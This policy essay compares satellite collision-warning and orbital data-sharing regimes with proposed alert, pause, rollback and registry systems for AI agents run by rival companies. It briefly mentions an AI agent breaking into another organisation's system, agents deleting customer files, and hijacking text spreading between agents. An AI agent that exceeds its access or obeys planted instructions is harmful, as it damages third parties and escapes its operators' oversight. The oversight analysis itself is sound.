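An operator would have to decide in advance what each kind of outside alert can trigger. Oktenli's distinction between small and large manoeuvres suggests a starting point. A credible alert might automatically pause an agent for a minute, while cancelling its task or undoing its work would require a person's approval. Even a short pause can cause trouble if the agent is halfway through moving a database, so the pause should come at a safe point where possible.

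A warning is harder to act on when the agent has sub-agents. The parent has to stop first, so that it can't replace them. Its operator can then stop any sub-agents on its own systems, but has to ask other companies to stop those running on theirs. One safeguard would be to give every sub-agent a permission that expires after five minutes unless the parent renews it. Once the parent stopped, even sub-agents that nobody could find would stop within five minutes, although a network fault could also block renewals and stop healthy ones.

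Stopping an agent doesn't repair what it has already done. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which are standard ways to cancel or undo an agent's actions, much as banks reverse fraudulent payments. Two users could agree to a deal on the condition that a neutral third party can reverse it if one user's agent manipulated the other's.

Rollbacks can't undo physical harm or make a recipient forget leaked data. They may also hurt people who relied on the original action, such as a shop owner who has ordered stock to fill a sale. If rollbacks are too easy, developers and users may take less care because others bear the cost of their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest that insurance could limit this problem by making users pay part of the cost.

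### When two operators receive the same alert

An alert should name who has to act, as the earlier example of two agents sharing a $50,000 bank account shows. The payments agent plans to pay $30,000 in bills while the savings agent plans to move out $40,000. Suppose the bank warns both operators of the conflict at 13:50 but doesn't say which agent should wait.

| Payments agent | Savings agent | Result |
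|---|---|---|
| Continues | Waits | The bills are paid and 20,000 dollars remain |
| Waits | Continues | Only 10,000 dollars remain, too little to pay the bills |
| Waits | Waits | Nothing happens, and the conflict returns if both try again at the same time |
| Continues | Continues | The account is overdrawn by 20,000 dollars |

The only good result is for one particular agent to wait while the other proceeds. If both operators automatically pause after any alert, both agents always wait. If both operators assume that the other will wait, neither agent ever does. Choosing at random helps a little. If each agent independently waits with probability w, the chance of the good result is w(1 − w), which is never more than 25 percent.

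The bank could avoid this by telling the savings agent to wait until 14:20, when the payments agent is due to finish. If the savings agent's operator hasn't confirmed by 14:05, the bank could refuse the transfer until 14:20. This resembles SpaceX's agreements, in which one party acts first and another is the backup, except that the bank can enforce the rule on its own accounts.

When no single host controls everything the agents are using, the operators would need to agree beforehand on which agent must act on a warning. The agent whose work is easier to postpone could wait, much as the more manoeuvrable satellite moves under the Space Safety Coalition's rules. The operators would also need a tie-breaker for when both agents' work is equally easy to postpone.

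In a simulation by Borowitz and colleagues, the satellite with the higher catalogue number had to move. One Chinese constellation made more than half of all the manoeuvres because its satellites had the highest numbers. Agent operators could divide the work more evenly by calculating a hash from both agents' identifiers and the alert number, then using whether the result is odd or even to decide which agent waits. Both sides would get the same answer without contacting each other.

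## Why rivals share orbital data, and whether AI operators would

Rules about who must act on a warning only help if someone sends one. Before two satellites collided in February 2009, the American and Russian militaries both had accurate tracking data on them, but neither had checked that pair, and nobody warned the company that could have moved one of them. Most of today's data sharing grew out of that collision.

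### The collision of 2009

Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a defunct Russian military satellite, collided about 800 kilometres above Siberia. They hit almost at right angles, at nearly 10 kilometres per second.

Before Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided, a free online service called SOCRATES had publicly predicted that they would pass close to each other. It searched the public catalogue for close approaches twice a day, and Kelso's *Analysis of the Iridium 33-Cosmos 2251 Collision* shows that it listed this pair in all 14 of its reports in the week before the collision. But the predicted distance varied widely, from 117 metres on 6 February to 1,243 metres the next day. The last report, less than two hours before the collision, gave 584 metres, which ranked the pair 152nd among all the close approaches expected in the following week. The Iridium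 fleet alone had more than 1,000 predicted approaches within five kilometres each week, and Kelso concludes that nobody could have picked out the dangerous one from such rough data.

According to *2009 Iridium-Cosmos Collision* (Weeden, 2010), the militaries' more precise data would have shown a very close approach, but neither country was screening either satellite. Brian Weeden, who had trained orbital analysts in the US Air Force, explains in *Billiards in space* that the US military screened only some of about 400 American satellites, giving priority to crewed spacecraft and then to critical military and intelligence satellites. The main obstacle to screening more was a shortage of trained analysts, rather than of radars or computers.

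Iridium had received warnings earlier. In June 2007 its vice president John Campbell said that the military was reporting about 400 approaches a week, with errors so large that a manoeuvre might cause a collision instead of preventing one. The Space Review's *Billiards in space* quotes his estimate that each approach carried a risk of about 1 in 50 million. At that rate, ten years would bring 208,000 approaches and about a 0.4 percent chance of a collision. The collision happened after 20 months, so either Iridium was very unlucky or the estimate was too low.

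The warnings had stopped at some point in between. According to Weeden, this was because there were too many of them and they were inaccurate. The first attempt at sharing therefore failed even though the warnings were free and the recipient had good reason to want them.

### How sharing grew

After the collision the US military began screening the whole Iridium fleet with its precise data, and by the end of 2009 it was screening almost all of the roughly 1,000 active satellites. It warned operators 72 hours ahead if another object was due to pass within one kilometre in low orbit, or five kilometres in geostationary orbit.

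Operators get these warnings through Space-Track, a free US government website that also holds the public catalogue and operators' contact details. The Space Force squadron responsible sent 23 million conjunction data messages (CDMs) from 2014 to 2018, according to The Space Review's *How has traffic been managed in the sky, on waterways*.

In 2009 Weeden described three options for the United States: publish its precise catalogue, keep the catalogue secret and warn everyone itself, or support an international civilian system. It mostly chose the second. Operators who want more than warnings can sign a sharing agreement, which lets them ask for help with tasks such as planning a manoeuvre or tracing radio interference. Singer's *100th space sharing agreement signed, Romania Space Agency joins* lists 20 nations, two intergovernmental organisations and 78 companies as the first hundred partners.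 By July 2021 there were 100 commercial agreements and 26 participating nations, according to U.S. Space Command's *USSPACECOM signs 100th commercial agreement to share space data, service* (2021). The military also receives data from its partners.

Commercial operators set up their own exchange, the Space Data Association, in 2009. By 2020 it had 29 members with 780 satellites. Most members were communications companies, many of which compete for the same customers. Under the association's legal agreements, members send their data to a centre run by an outside firm. The centre puts the data into a common format and removes proprietary information before passing the rest to other members.

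The association's data appear to improve predictions considerably. In a 2022 US government trial that covered only geostationary satellites, COMSPOC, a tracking company that works with the association, judged its own results to be seven times more accurate than the current standard. Payload, a space news site, attributes the improvement to the association's data.

Other governments have built services too. According to Silverstein, the European Union's service had more than 190 operators in 2023 and offered a portal where operators affected by the same conjunction could coordinate their decisions. Through the Asia-Pacific Space Cooperation Organization, China leads a separate network that began with telescopes in Iran, Pakistan and Peru.

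The United States has been trying to move civilian warnings from the military to the Department of Commerce since a presidential directive ordered the change in 2018. The department's Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) began sending warnings to test users in September 2024. By the time SpaceX joined as the tenth test user, TraCSS could check an operator's planned path in two to five minutes, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*. The other nine included Iridium, Intelsat, Telesat and Eutelsat OneWeb, which all sell satellite communications. TraCSS charges no direct fees.

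TraCSS was due to be fully operational in January 2026. *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) reported in August that more than 70 owners and operators had joined but that the system was still a pilot. Democracy Now!'s *Las fuerzas armadas de EE.UU. otorgan a SpaceX acceso a los datos* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency dismissed dozens of TraCSS staff in 2025, and that the Trump administration has repeatedly tried to cut the programme's budget. Musk also runs SpaceX, whose Stargaze service does some of the same work as TraCSS.

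The military has since given SpaceX some of the data it withholds from most operators. In a deal reported in September 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply Stargaze's observations in return for access to a high-accuracy military catalogue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026). Democracy Now! describes the data as among the Pentagon's most sensitive, while the Space Force says its exchanges with companies involve controlled but unclassified information. Other companies worry about how the deal will affect the market for commercial warnings.

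### What China and the United States have told each other

China and the United States have found it much harder to coordinate. The two Starlink encounters that China reported to the UN in 2021 show how little each side knew about the other's intentions.

In the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities* (2021), China says that the satellite Starlink-1095 stayed at about 555 kilometres until it began to descend in May. By late June it was at 382 kilometres, close to the Chinese space station's altitude of about 390, and the station moved out of its way on 1 July. The station moved again in October to avoid Starlink-2305, which was manoeuvring continuously. China says it didn't know the satellite's planned manoeuvres and couldn't properly assess the error in its predicted orbit.

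The United States replied in the United Nations' *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022, adressée au Secrétaire général* (2022) that it had sent China safety information since November 2014, including emergency notices about China's crewed spacecraft. It said it sent none in these cases because it did not consider the probability of collision high enough, and that it knew of no attempt by China to get in touch. A Chinese spokesman answered that officials had emailed the American side several times and received no reply. The Space Review quotes both statements in *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* but could not establish which was right.

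The astronomer Jonathan McDowell calculated that Starlink-2305 would have passed within a kilometre of the Chinese station. NASA, by comparison, looks closely at any object expected to enter a box around the International Space Station about 4 kilometres deep, 50 kilometres wide and 50 kilometres long. Space Daily's *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses* (2022) reports that China also objected to the idea that the United States could decide alone what threshold counts as an emergency.

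In February 2022 the argument led China to begin publishing its space station's orbit every day, though only in the rough two-line format of the public American catalogue.

Direct contact took longer. NASA's Alvin Drew told a congress in Sydney in October 2025 that for years his agency had sent China notes saying it would move its own satellite and asking China to leave its satellite where it was. China often didn't reply, and once its satellite moved anyway, without causing harm. The day before Drew spoke, China's space agency had contacted NASA first, offering to move its satellite and asking NASA not to move its own. Drew said this had never happened before.

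The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* leaves open whether China changed its policy out of concern for safety or because its own growing constellations gave it more to lose. Sayers notes that neither country shared more than it had to. For a single conjunction, they needed to know only which satellites were involved and which one would move.

The contact did not end the wider dispute. China still cites the two 2021 encounters when it complains about Starlink. China in Space's *China Lodges Informal Complaint Against Starlink, U.S. Commercial Satellite Constellations* reports one such statement, made when the constellation had about ten thousand satellites.

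### Why sharing worked in orbit

Free warnings exist largely because the US government has paid for them. The military would track satellites anyway to watch for threats, so warning other operators accounts for only part of the cost. Borowitz (2022), in *Space Situational Awareness*, told a House subcommittee that providing free warnings also served American interests. More than half of the roughly 5,000 working satellites at the time had links to the United States, which relied on space more than any other country. Fewer operators would use the warnings if the government charged for them. She compared them to tornado warnings, which the government gives away even though companies could sell them.

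Money doesn't fully explain it, though, because the same government was already paying for the radars in February 2009. The Space Data Association and Stargaze also show that operators can run exchanges themselves, and the trouble at TraCSS shows the risk of depending on one government's budget.

The ability to track satellites by radar without their operators' permission seems more important. The United States could warn China about risks to Chinese spacecraft without first asking China where they were. An operator also gains less by hiding a satellite, since others will usually find it. Secrecy is becoming harder as tracking spreads. The company LeoLabs says it follows 99.3 percent of the objects in the US public catalogue, and amateurs run their own tracking networks. However, no sensor could have shown China what Starlink-2305 would do next. Operators still have to agree to share their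 plans, which are the most useful part of the exchange.

Operators share an interest in preventing collisions because the debris can endanger satellites that were not involved. By September 2010 trackers had catalogued 1,875 fragments larger than ten centimetres from Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, and analysts expected more than half of the Iridium debris to stay in orbit for at least a century. In one week in August 2009, Kelso found 108 predicted approaches between Cosmos 2251 fragments and the satellites of Orbcomm, a company not involved in the collision.

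But when a danger threatens everyone, each operator may be tempted to leave the work to others. Campbell described Iridium's approach before the collision as "grit our teeth and hold our breath". Many operators still don't publish their satellites' planned paths. SpaceX and Amazon, which compete to sell satellite internet, do exchange ephemerides and manoeuvre plans. Both plan to have thousands of satellites in low orbit, so each would suffer much of the damage from a collision there. This suggests that whether an operator shares information depends more on how much of the harm it would suffer itself than on whether debris threatens everyone.

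Rivals can also share orbital data more easily because an orbit reveals relatively little about a business. A rival can learn where a communications satellite is without learning its customers' names or its prices. Military satellites are more sensitive. American officials who opposed publishing the precise catalogue argued that it would reveal the strengths and gaps of the tracking network and could help an enemy aim at satellites. Weeden answered that governments could leave secret satellites out of a shared system if they accepted responsibility for keeping them clear of other satellites.

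Common formats made sharing easier, but they probably didn't start it. The US military was already warning nearly all operators by the end of 2009, and the Conjunction Data Message (CDM) standard dates from 2013. A common format also doesn't guarantee that analysts will agree on the risk. In April 2021 the European service estimated a one-in-five chance that a dead weather satellite would hit a discarded rocket stage, while other analysts put it at one in fifty.

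Satellite operators still lack even basic contact details for one another. Amazon's Josef Koller said in Sydney that about 1,500 working satellites crossed his company's orbits and that it had contact details for only half of them. Staff once phoned a Korean operator about a possible collision, and the person who answered said they had not ordered anything from Amazon. Peng Zhang of the Chinese company GalaxySpace also had trouble finding out whom to call.

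The evidence suggests that warnings reach almost everyone, including rivals, because satellites can be tracked without their operators' consent and a government is willing to pay. These two factors don't explain why some operators also disclose their plans. Operators do that only if they expect to gain from it.

### When it pays to warn a rival

An operator who looks only at its own costs and benefits will send a warning if:

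s · Δp · H > c

H is the total harm if the accident happens, Δp is how much the warning lowers its probability, and s is the share of the harm that would fall on the operator sending the warning. The burden of disclosure, c, includes staff time, lost secrets and legal risk.

Suppose a warning would lower the chance of a billion-dollar accident by 1 in 10,000, which makes it worth $100,000 to everyone together. An operator that would bear half of the harm gains $50,000 by sending it, but one that would bear 1 percent gains only $1,000. If disclosure costs $5,000, the first operator will send the warning but the second will not, even though the warning is worth 20 times its cost to everyone together.

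These numbers are invented, but the inequality helps explain several features of sharing in orbit. SpaceX has more satellites at risk than anyone else, so its s is high in many encounters, and it publishes its flight paths. A university with one small satellite has a low s and may not have the staff to publish its own.

The cost per warning also falls as an operator sends more of them. Suppose that software, legal advice and a staffed contact cost $1 million a year, and each extra warning costs almost nothing. An operator that gains $50,000 from each warning breaks even at 20 warnings a year, while one that gains $1,000 needs 1,000 warnings. Large satellite fleets can spread the expense over many conjunctions, and governments can cover the shortfall for small fleets, as the United States has done.

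An operator may also send a warning that hardly helps it today because it hopes to receive one later. If each warning raises the chance of getting a warning worth $50,000 in return by 10 percentage points, it is worth another $5,000 on average. With the direct gain of $1,000, the total of $6,000 exceeds a disclosure cost of $5,000. The Space Data Association strengthens this incentive to reciprocate by passing data on to its members, and Stargaze does so by requiring operators to submit their own ephemerides.

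The inequality leaves out motives that may matter a great deal, such as professional norms, fear of bad publicity and concern for other people. NASA had reason to contact China even when it got no answer, because its own satellite was in danger, but its staff may well have done the same for someone else's satellite. The inequality is most useful for judging whether sharing will last once it becomes expensive or embarrassing.

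### How much of the harm would AI operators bear?

Whether AI operators would share data depends on the kind of harm. When two agents conflict, both operators lose something. If two coding agents keep undoing each other's work, each company pays for wasted computing and has an unhappy customer. If a payments agent and a savings agent overdraw an account, both operators have let the same customer down. In these cases s may be close to a half, as it is for two satellites of similar value.

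When an agent breaks into someone else's system, most of the harm falls on people outside the company that operates it. In the Medicare breach, the risk fell on an Australian agency and the patients whose records it might hold. OpenAI risked its own reputation by telling the agency, so its potential losses gave it little reason to hurry, though other factors may also have delayed its email.

Rivalry can further weaken the incentive to warn others. A satellite operator that sees a competitor's satellite heading for a piece of debris has a selfish reason to speak up, since fragments from the collision could hit its own satellites. If a competitor's AI agent is deleting a customer's files, the damage may go no further, and the customer may look for a new supplier, so an operator that noticed the problem could profit by staying silent.

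AI companies do share one danger that resembles debris. A serious accident with one company's agents could make customers distrust all agents or lead governments to restrict them. Nobody can measure this danger the way Kelso counted approaches between fragments and satellites, and a company might expect the blame to fall mainly on its rival. The shared danger therefore gives companies a reason to support some common system, but gives each company only a weak reason to report a particular failure.

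| Who has the information | What it knows | Likely share of the harm | Main reason to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator in a conflict | Another agent keeps reversing its agent's work | Large | It would reveal part of the agent's task |
| An operator whose agent broke in somewhere | Its agent entered another organisation's system | Small | Lawsuits and bad publicity |
| A competitor that only observes | A rival's agent is harming the rival's customer | None, or it may gain | The rival's loss |
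| An operator under attack | Text that hijacks agents is spreading | Large, if the attack may return | It would reveal that its agent was vulnerable |
| The website where agents meet | Agents are damaging shared data | Large | It might offend paying customers |

This table is a rough judgement, but it suggests that a general promise to "share" would work very differently from case to case. Operators would probably send alerts about conflicts without much pressure, but they might send alerts about break-ins only if the law required it.

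### Trade secrets, lawsuits and competition law

An agent's record can reveal far more than a satellite's orbit does. Activity logs may contain a customer's instructions, a list of suppliers, the prices an agent was willing to pay, or the wording a developer uses to control its model. Even a brief declared plan is sensitive. If an operator tells a marketplace that its agent will buy 40,000 units of a part tomorrow, a rival who sees the message can buy first.

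The Space Data Association's method could limit what agent operators reveal to rivals. Operators could send their agents' plans to a neutral body, which would compare them and tell two operators only that their agents are going to change the same file at the same time. Neither would see the other's instructions. The messages between NASA and China show that a very short exchange can achieve a lot. The method would work less well when a conflict between agents depends on details, because a warning without those details may not tell the operator what to change.

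Liability affects both sides of the inequality. Suppose an operator would bear 1 percent of the harm itself, and courts would make it pay the rest in half of all cases. Its expected share rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent, so a warning that was worth $1,000 to it becomes worth about $50,000. In this respect strict liability encourages warnings.

But if the harm happens anyway, or has already happened, the victim may use the alert as evidence of who was responsible. A 1 percent chance that a disclosure leads to a $10 million judgment costs an operator $100,000 on average, as much as the warning in the example is worth to everyone. The draft rules of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) contain no safe harbour from this liability. A complete safe harbour, however, would give companies less reason to prevent harm, because they could escape liability by reporting it.

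As a compromise, courts could refuse to treat a prompt warning as an admission of fault, while victims could still use other records to prove their case. Companies that sent a warning within, say, a day might pay reduced damages. This would reward speed, which matters most in a live alert.

Competition law is another obstacle, because authorities worry when rivals tell each other what they plan to do. Satellite operators can share manoeuvre plans while revealing little about the price of satellite internet, but when an agent buys, sells or bids, its planned action may itself be a commercial decision. Two companies that exchanged their pricing agents' plans to avoid a conflict could end up fixing prices, whether or not they meant to.

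In a 2014 joint policy statement, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing of cyber-threat information. They distinguished technical details of attacks from competitively sensitive information such as future prices and business plans. An alert that an agent is deleting files seems to fall in the technical category. A purchasing agent's plan for next week looks like a business plan, so it would be safer to give it to an independent body that never shows it to competitors.

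### Who would pay, and which countries would take part

The main source of free satellite warnings is a government network that observes satellites as a by-product of national defence, and no government runs a similar network for AI agents. A service for agents should be much cheaper because it wouldn't need radars, but it would still need yearly funding for engineers, lawyers and people who answer urgent messages at night. Members' fees could cover this, though fees tend to keep out the small operators that are hardest to reach. The recent history of TraCSS is a reason not to rely on one government's budget.

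The White House has not set up a data exchange between AI companies. Its Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by the companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow. These steps concern how each company manages its own systems, although an internal safety team could serve as the company's contact for an exchange.

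Chinese and Western systems may also diverge. China plans to make its own identity codes for agents compulsory, while American companies are backing schemes such as the Agent Name Service. Countries also keep separate satellite catalogues, but these cause less confusion because they are based on observations of the same objects. If an American and a Chinese catalogue list a satellite under different numbers, analysts can compare the two orbits and see that they match. Agent registries have no shared observations to compare, so an operator that knows only an agent's Chinese code would need someone to look up the owner in the Chinese system and agree to pass on a message.

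US and Chinese agent registries could cooperate without merging their records, much as the two countries' space agencies coordinated a manoeuvre in 2025 without merging their catalogues. Each registry could keep a staffed desk that forwards alerts from the other. Governments would find this easier for a runaway shopping agent than for one that has entered a government network, where each side might suspect spying. The quarrel over the Chinese space station also suggests that the two countries should agree in advance on what counts as urgent.

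### Whether security firms' habits will carry over

The most encouraging precedent comes from computer security, where companies that compete for customers routinely tell each other about attacks. The alliance behind SAFE expects AI companies to do the same, and there are good reasons why they might. An attacker who succeeds against one company will probably try the others, so s is high. A suspicious internet address or a fingerprint of a malicious file reveals very little about the company that found it, so c is low. The recipient can block the address at once without learning who the victim was. Many companies also already employ people to read and send such messages, so much of the fixed cost is already paid.

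Some alerts about agents fit this pattern closely. If hostile text is spreading from agent to agent, an operator can share the text and where it appeared without disclosing any customer's data, and every recipient can then filter it out. Operators could have shared the instructions that attackers planted on Moltbook in this way.

Operators are much less likely to share data about their own failures than about outside threats. When security firms share threat data, the culprit is usually an outsider whom nobody wants to protect, but in the Medicare breach it was the reporting company's own agent. Telling others about such a failure invites lawsuits and lost sales, and may protect strangers more than the company. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the alliance when the SAFE draft came out, which is consistent with this reluctance.

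Supporters can reply that security firms also had to learn to disclose embarrassing facts, and that customers came to expect it. The same could happen with agents. A bank choosing between two AI companies might prefer the one that reports its failures promptly, and that preference would give companies a reason to disclose. But customers can reward honesty only if they find out which companies stay quiet. In the case of the German wiki, the public learned about OpenAI's agents only from outside researchers.

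Websites and other services where agents interact could make sharing a condition of access. A code host could require every operator to name a contact, accept alerts and answer them within a set time. The host has a large stake in keeping its service working and can refuse access to operators that don't comply. Hosts are not always neutral. Microsoft, for example, owns the code host GitHub and also sells coding agents. Even so, an operator that wants to reach the host's users has a reason to accept these terms, whatever its share of the harm.

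## Privacy, security and control of a shared registry

A website that makes every visiting agent identify itself also collects a record of who sent the agent and what that person wanted. People could use those records for much more than sending warnings.

### What a registry could reveal

An agent's instructions may reveal more about a person than a browsing history does, as the digital-identity specialist Flanagan (2026) illustrates in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* The history shows which airline websites the person visited, while the instructions may show that the person has a medical condition, has a spending limit, and is flying to a job interview without telling an employer. Flanagan is particularly concerned that identifiers could let different services connect a person's activities.

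An identifier by itself reveals nothing about the user, but Chan and colleagues point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that the times and details in an incident report might. Suppose a deployer has a million users and a report contains three unrelated facts, each true of one user in a hundred. On average, only one user will match all three.

The deployer may keep a table linking identifiers to user accounts, which thieves could steal or a government could demand. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues write that agents may be easier to watch than people, because agents' activity already passes through deployers. A few companies dominate cloud computing, so requiring them to monitor customers' agents could mean monitoring much of society.

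Someone who recognises the same agent on many websites can also try to influence it. Advertisers might steer it towards their products, and political campaigns might use it to sway its user's vote. If registries added information about users, services could rank those users and might turn some away for resembling past fraudsters.

A shared registry can reveal companies' plans. If a firm registers 200 new agents for Portuguese tax returns, its rivals can guess where it is about to expand. A registry that lists software versions also helps attackers, because anyone who finds a flaw in one version can look up the operators still running it.

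Websites may have commercial reasons to ask agents for identification. Flanagan notes that an agent can compare prices and buy something without its user seeing an advertisement, which threatens some business models. A site could therefore demand identifiers, citing safety, and use them to block such agents.

### Secrecy and control in orbit

Governments register military satellites in vague terms, as Russia does, and also leave gaps in public orbital data. The public American catalogue lists some secret satellites without their orbits, so other operators can't screen for close approaches to them and rely on the military to do it. Amateur astronomers have worked out some of the missing orbits. If a government kept its AI agents out of a registry, amateurs would have no comparable way to find them.

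Commercial operators also have secrets that precise orbital data can reveal, such as whether a satellite is working properly and how long it is likely to last (Suh, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025, *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis*).

Whoever runs the sensors also decides what others may see. Because the US military withholds its precise catalogue, most operators can't repeat its screening. Operators that use SpaceX's Stargaze must share their planned paths with a company that may compete with them, and those that depend on the service have less power to object if the terms change.

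Europe has spread this control more widely. According to the European Commission (2026), 19 countries contribute to EU SST, the European Union's tracking service, which uses about 70 sensors and protects more than 690 satellites. France, Spain and Italy manage its three operations centres (EU SST, 2026). The service doesn't depend on one country's sensors, though its users still have to trust the partnership.

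### Ways to reveal less

An agent could show a different identifier to each website. This would make it harder for websites to combine their records, though they might still link the identifiers by comparing times and purchases. Complaints could still reach the deployer, who would know which ones concerned the same agent. The deployer's table matching identifiers to agents would then be even more valuable to a thief.

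Selective disclosure means showing each party only the facts it needs. A shop may need proof that an agent can spend $500, but not the name of the person who gave it the money. Flanagan explains that a service can establish that an agent has authority without identifying the person behind it. But disclosure is hard to reverse, since a recipient can pass the information on. A powerful website could also refuse agents unless they reveal more than it needs.

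Chan and colleagues suggest varying how many stored records each person can see and in how much detail. A researcher might see monthly totals, while an investigator with an approved request might see one agent's full log. US derivatives markets provide a precedent, since the regulator collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can combine their accounts. Users could also appoint a data trust to decide who gets access. None of these measures protects the records if an insider leaks them or a court orders their release, so the safest choice is often not to collect them.

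In a federated system, each company or country would keep its own registry and answer queries from the others, so a thief who broke into one registry would not get the records in the others. However, an operator could refuse to answer an urgent query, and its government could still demand its records. The queries might also be revealing, because repeated queries about one company's agents suggest that something has gone wrong there.

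### How to calculate a collision probability without showing an orbit

Satellite operators usually have the best data about their own satellites. *Achieving Higher-Fidelity Conjunction Analyses Using Cryptography to Improve Information Sharing* (2014), a study by Hemenway, Welser and Baiocchi for the research organisation RAND, cites a comparison in which cooperative tracking reduced the average position error for GPS satellites by 88 percent. But some operators won't give their data to any outside body. The study examined whether secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs, could be fast enough to help.

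One version splits each number into random-looking pieces called shares. Suppose satellites A and B are 640 and 425 metres along a line. Each operator sends one share to each of three servers. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so minus 425 becomes 575.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's position | 112 | 305 | 223 | 640 |
| Minus B's position | 480 | 790 | 305 | 575 |
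| Sum on each server | 592 | 95 | 528 | 215 |

The operators choose the first two shares at random and set the third so that the total is correct. Someone who sees two of A's shares learns nothing about its position, because the third could be any number. The three sums still add up to 215 metres, the correct distance between the satellites.

The servers must keep that distance hidden, since operator A could subtract it from 640 to locate satellite B. They leave it in shares and continue the collision calculation. Each server can add shares on its own, but multiplying two hidden numbers requires the servers to exchange messages, which slows the calculation.

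ShareSat, a project by the Estonian company Cybernetica and ESA, uses this method. Varkel (2026), in *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, explains that ShareSat reveals only the satellites' identifiers, the time of closest approach and the probability of collision. ShareSat's three servers must belong to parties that don't pool their data.

Orbital calculation still has its ordinary difficulties when the data is hidden. Ephemerides give positions at intervals, so the software has to estimate the positions in between. Varkel tested ways of doing this by removing known points from real trajectories and estimating them from their neighbours. A straight line between two points was wrong by about 15 kilometres on average, and a curve through six points by three centimetres.

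Suh and colleagues propose a different method based on homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to add and multiply numbers without decrypting them:

1. Both operators encrypt their satellites' positions, velocities, sizes and uncertainties, and send them to a server.
2. The server generates random points that match the combined uncertainty, still in encrypted form.
3. For each point, it has to find out whether the satellites would collide, which means comparing two encrypted numbers. It disguises both in the same way and sends them to one operator to decrypt and compare. For example, multiplying 9 and 25 by 6 and adding 11 gives 65 and 161, which hides the originals but not which is larger.
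4. The share of points that would mean a collision is the estimated probability.

This method needs many points when the probability is small. To estimate a 1-in-10,000 chance to within about 10 percent, the server needs roughly a million points. For Starlink's threshold of 3 in 10 million, it needs more than 300 million. Suh and colleagues leave efficiency tests and a detailed security analysis to later work. Their design assumes a politically neutral server.

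### From feasible to useful

Encrypted screening has been technically possible for more than a decade. *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* (Kamm and Willemson, 2013) described a working calculation and gave timings for its basic operations. *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) reported one that ran in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop without a third party.

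Encrypted calculations are still slow, which limits how operators could use them. Scientific American's *Cryptographers Could Prevent Satellite Collisions* reports that one early encrypted calculation took 90 seconds, compared with milliseconds for an ordinary one. At that rate, one machine would take more than 3,000 years to check all 1.1 billion pairs of tracked objects. Operators would first have to use rough public data to find the risky pairs, then run the encrypted calculation only on those.

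Operators may not need to hide all their data. Brandon, Stillman and colleagues, in *The Final Security Frontier* (2026), argue that earlier designs waste effort hiding positions, which observers can measure anyway. They hide the covariances instead, because these can reveal the quality of a satellite's sensors. On radiation-hardened hardware, their program took 7.38 seconds to work out how one satellite should steer around another nearby. This is a different calculation from the probability of collision, so the times for the two aren't directly comparable.

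Nobody was using the encrypted methods in practice when Scientific American's article appeared. Cybernetica said in October 2025 that ShareSat had passed laboratory validation and that the company was looking for a collision-avoidance service to adopt it.

### Why encryption doesn't stop false data

Many of these designs assume that participants follow the rules but try to learn more than they should. Stronger versions can catch a participant who tampers with the calculation, and Hemenway, Lu and colleagues show how to add such a check. But the check doesn't verify the original data. If an operator enters a position that is ten kilometres off, the collision probability will be wrong even though the software ran correctly, and the other operator can't inspect the data to find out why.

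Radar can reveal that a reported position is badly wrong, but it can't measure the operator's uncertainty about that position. Because of probability dilution, an operator who wanted to avoid a manoeuvre could exaggerate its uncertainty until the calculated collision probability fell below the usual threshold for manoeuvring.

An operator could also use false data to spy, by entering a series of invented positions and working out from the changes in collision probability where another satellite was. Even when the data are true, the results can leak information. Brandon and colleagues found that a satellite might infer the other satellite's covariance from its own steering instructions, so they add a small random error to the instructions.

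Operators could limit repeated calculations and require each participant to submit a signed hash of its data beforehand. After an accident, investigators could demand the original data, check them against the hash and compare them with tracking records. This would discourage lying but wouldn't prevent the accident.

The same kind of calculation could check two agents' plans for clashes without a neutral body having to read them. Exchanging hashes of file names would not be private enough, because a rival could hash thousands of likely names and look for matches. Even with a secure calculation, an operator could list every file it could think of to discover which ones the other agent would use. The host could block this by accepting only files that the agent has permission to change. The host could also compare each plan with what the agent later did, which is the nearest equivalent to checking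 a satellite's position by radar.

### False reports and false registrations

A warning system gives people a new way to interfere with each other. If every credible alert pauses an agent for one minute, a rival could stop the agent completely with 1,440 false but credible alerts a day. Attackers could also exploit rules about who must give way. Under the Space Safety Coalition's rules, the more manoeuvrable satellite generally moves, so an operator could save fuel by falsely claiming that its satellite can't manoeuvre.

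| Attack | Possible check | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting harm that never happened | Ask the host to confirm it from its own records | Some harm leaves no record there |
| Registering hundreds of agents to support one false report | Count reports by verified organisation, not by agent | An attacker can set up several companies |
| Reserving a file or account for longer than necessary | Charge for time that the agent doesn't use | Rich operators can afford to pay |
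| Claiming that an agent can't wait | Compare the claim with the agent's past behaviour | A new agent has no history |
| Hiding a change of model behind an old registration | Inspect registered systems at random | The operator can change the model between inspections |

Financial penalties could help too. Suppose a false alert is worth $200 to a dishonest sender, and investigators expose half of these senders. If exposed senders lose a deposit, the deposit has to be more than $400 to make lying unprofitable. But honest senders will often be wrong, and they may stay silent if a mistake costs them money. It would be fairer to take the deposit only when the sender has invented evidence.

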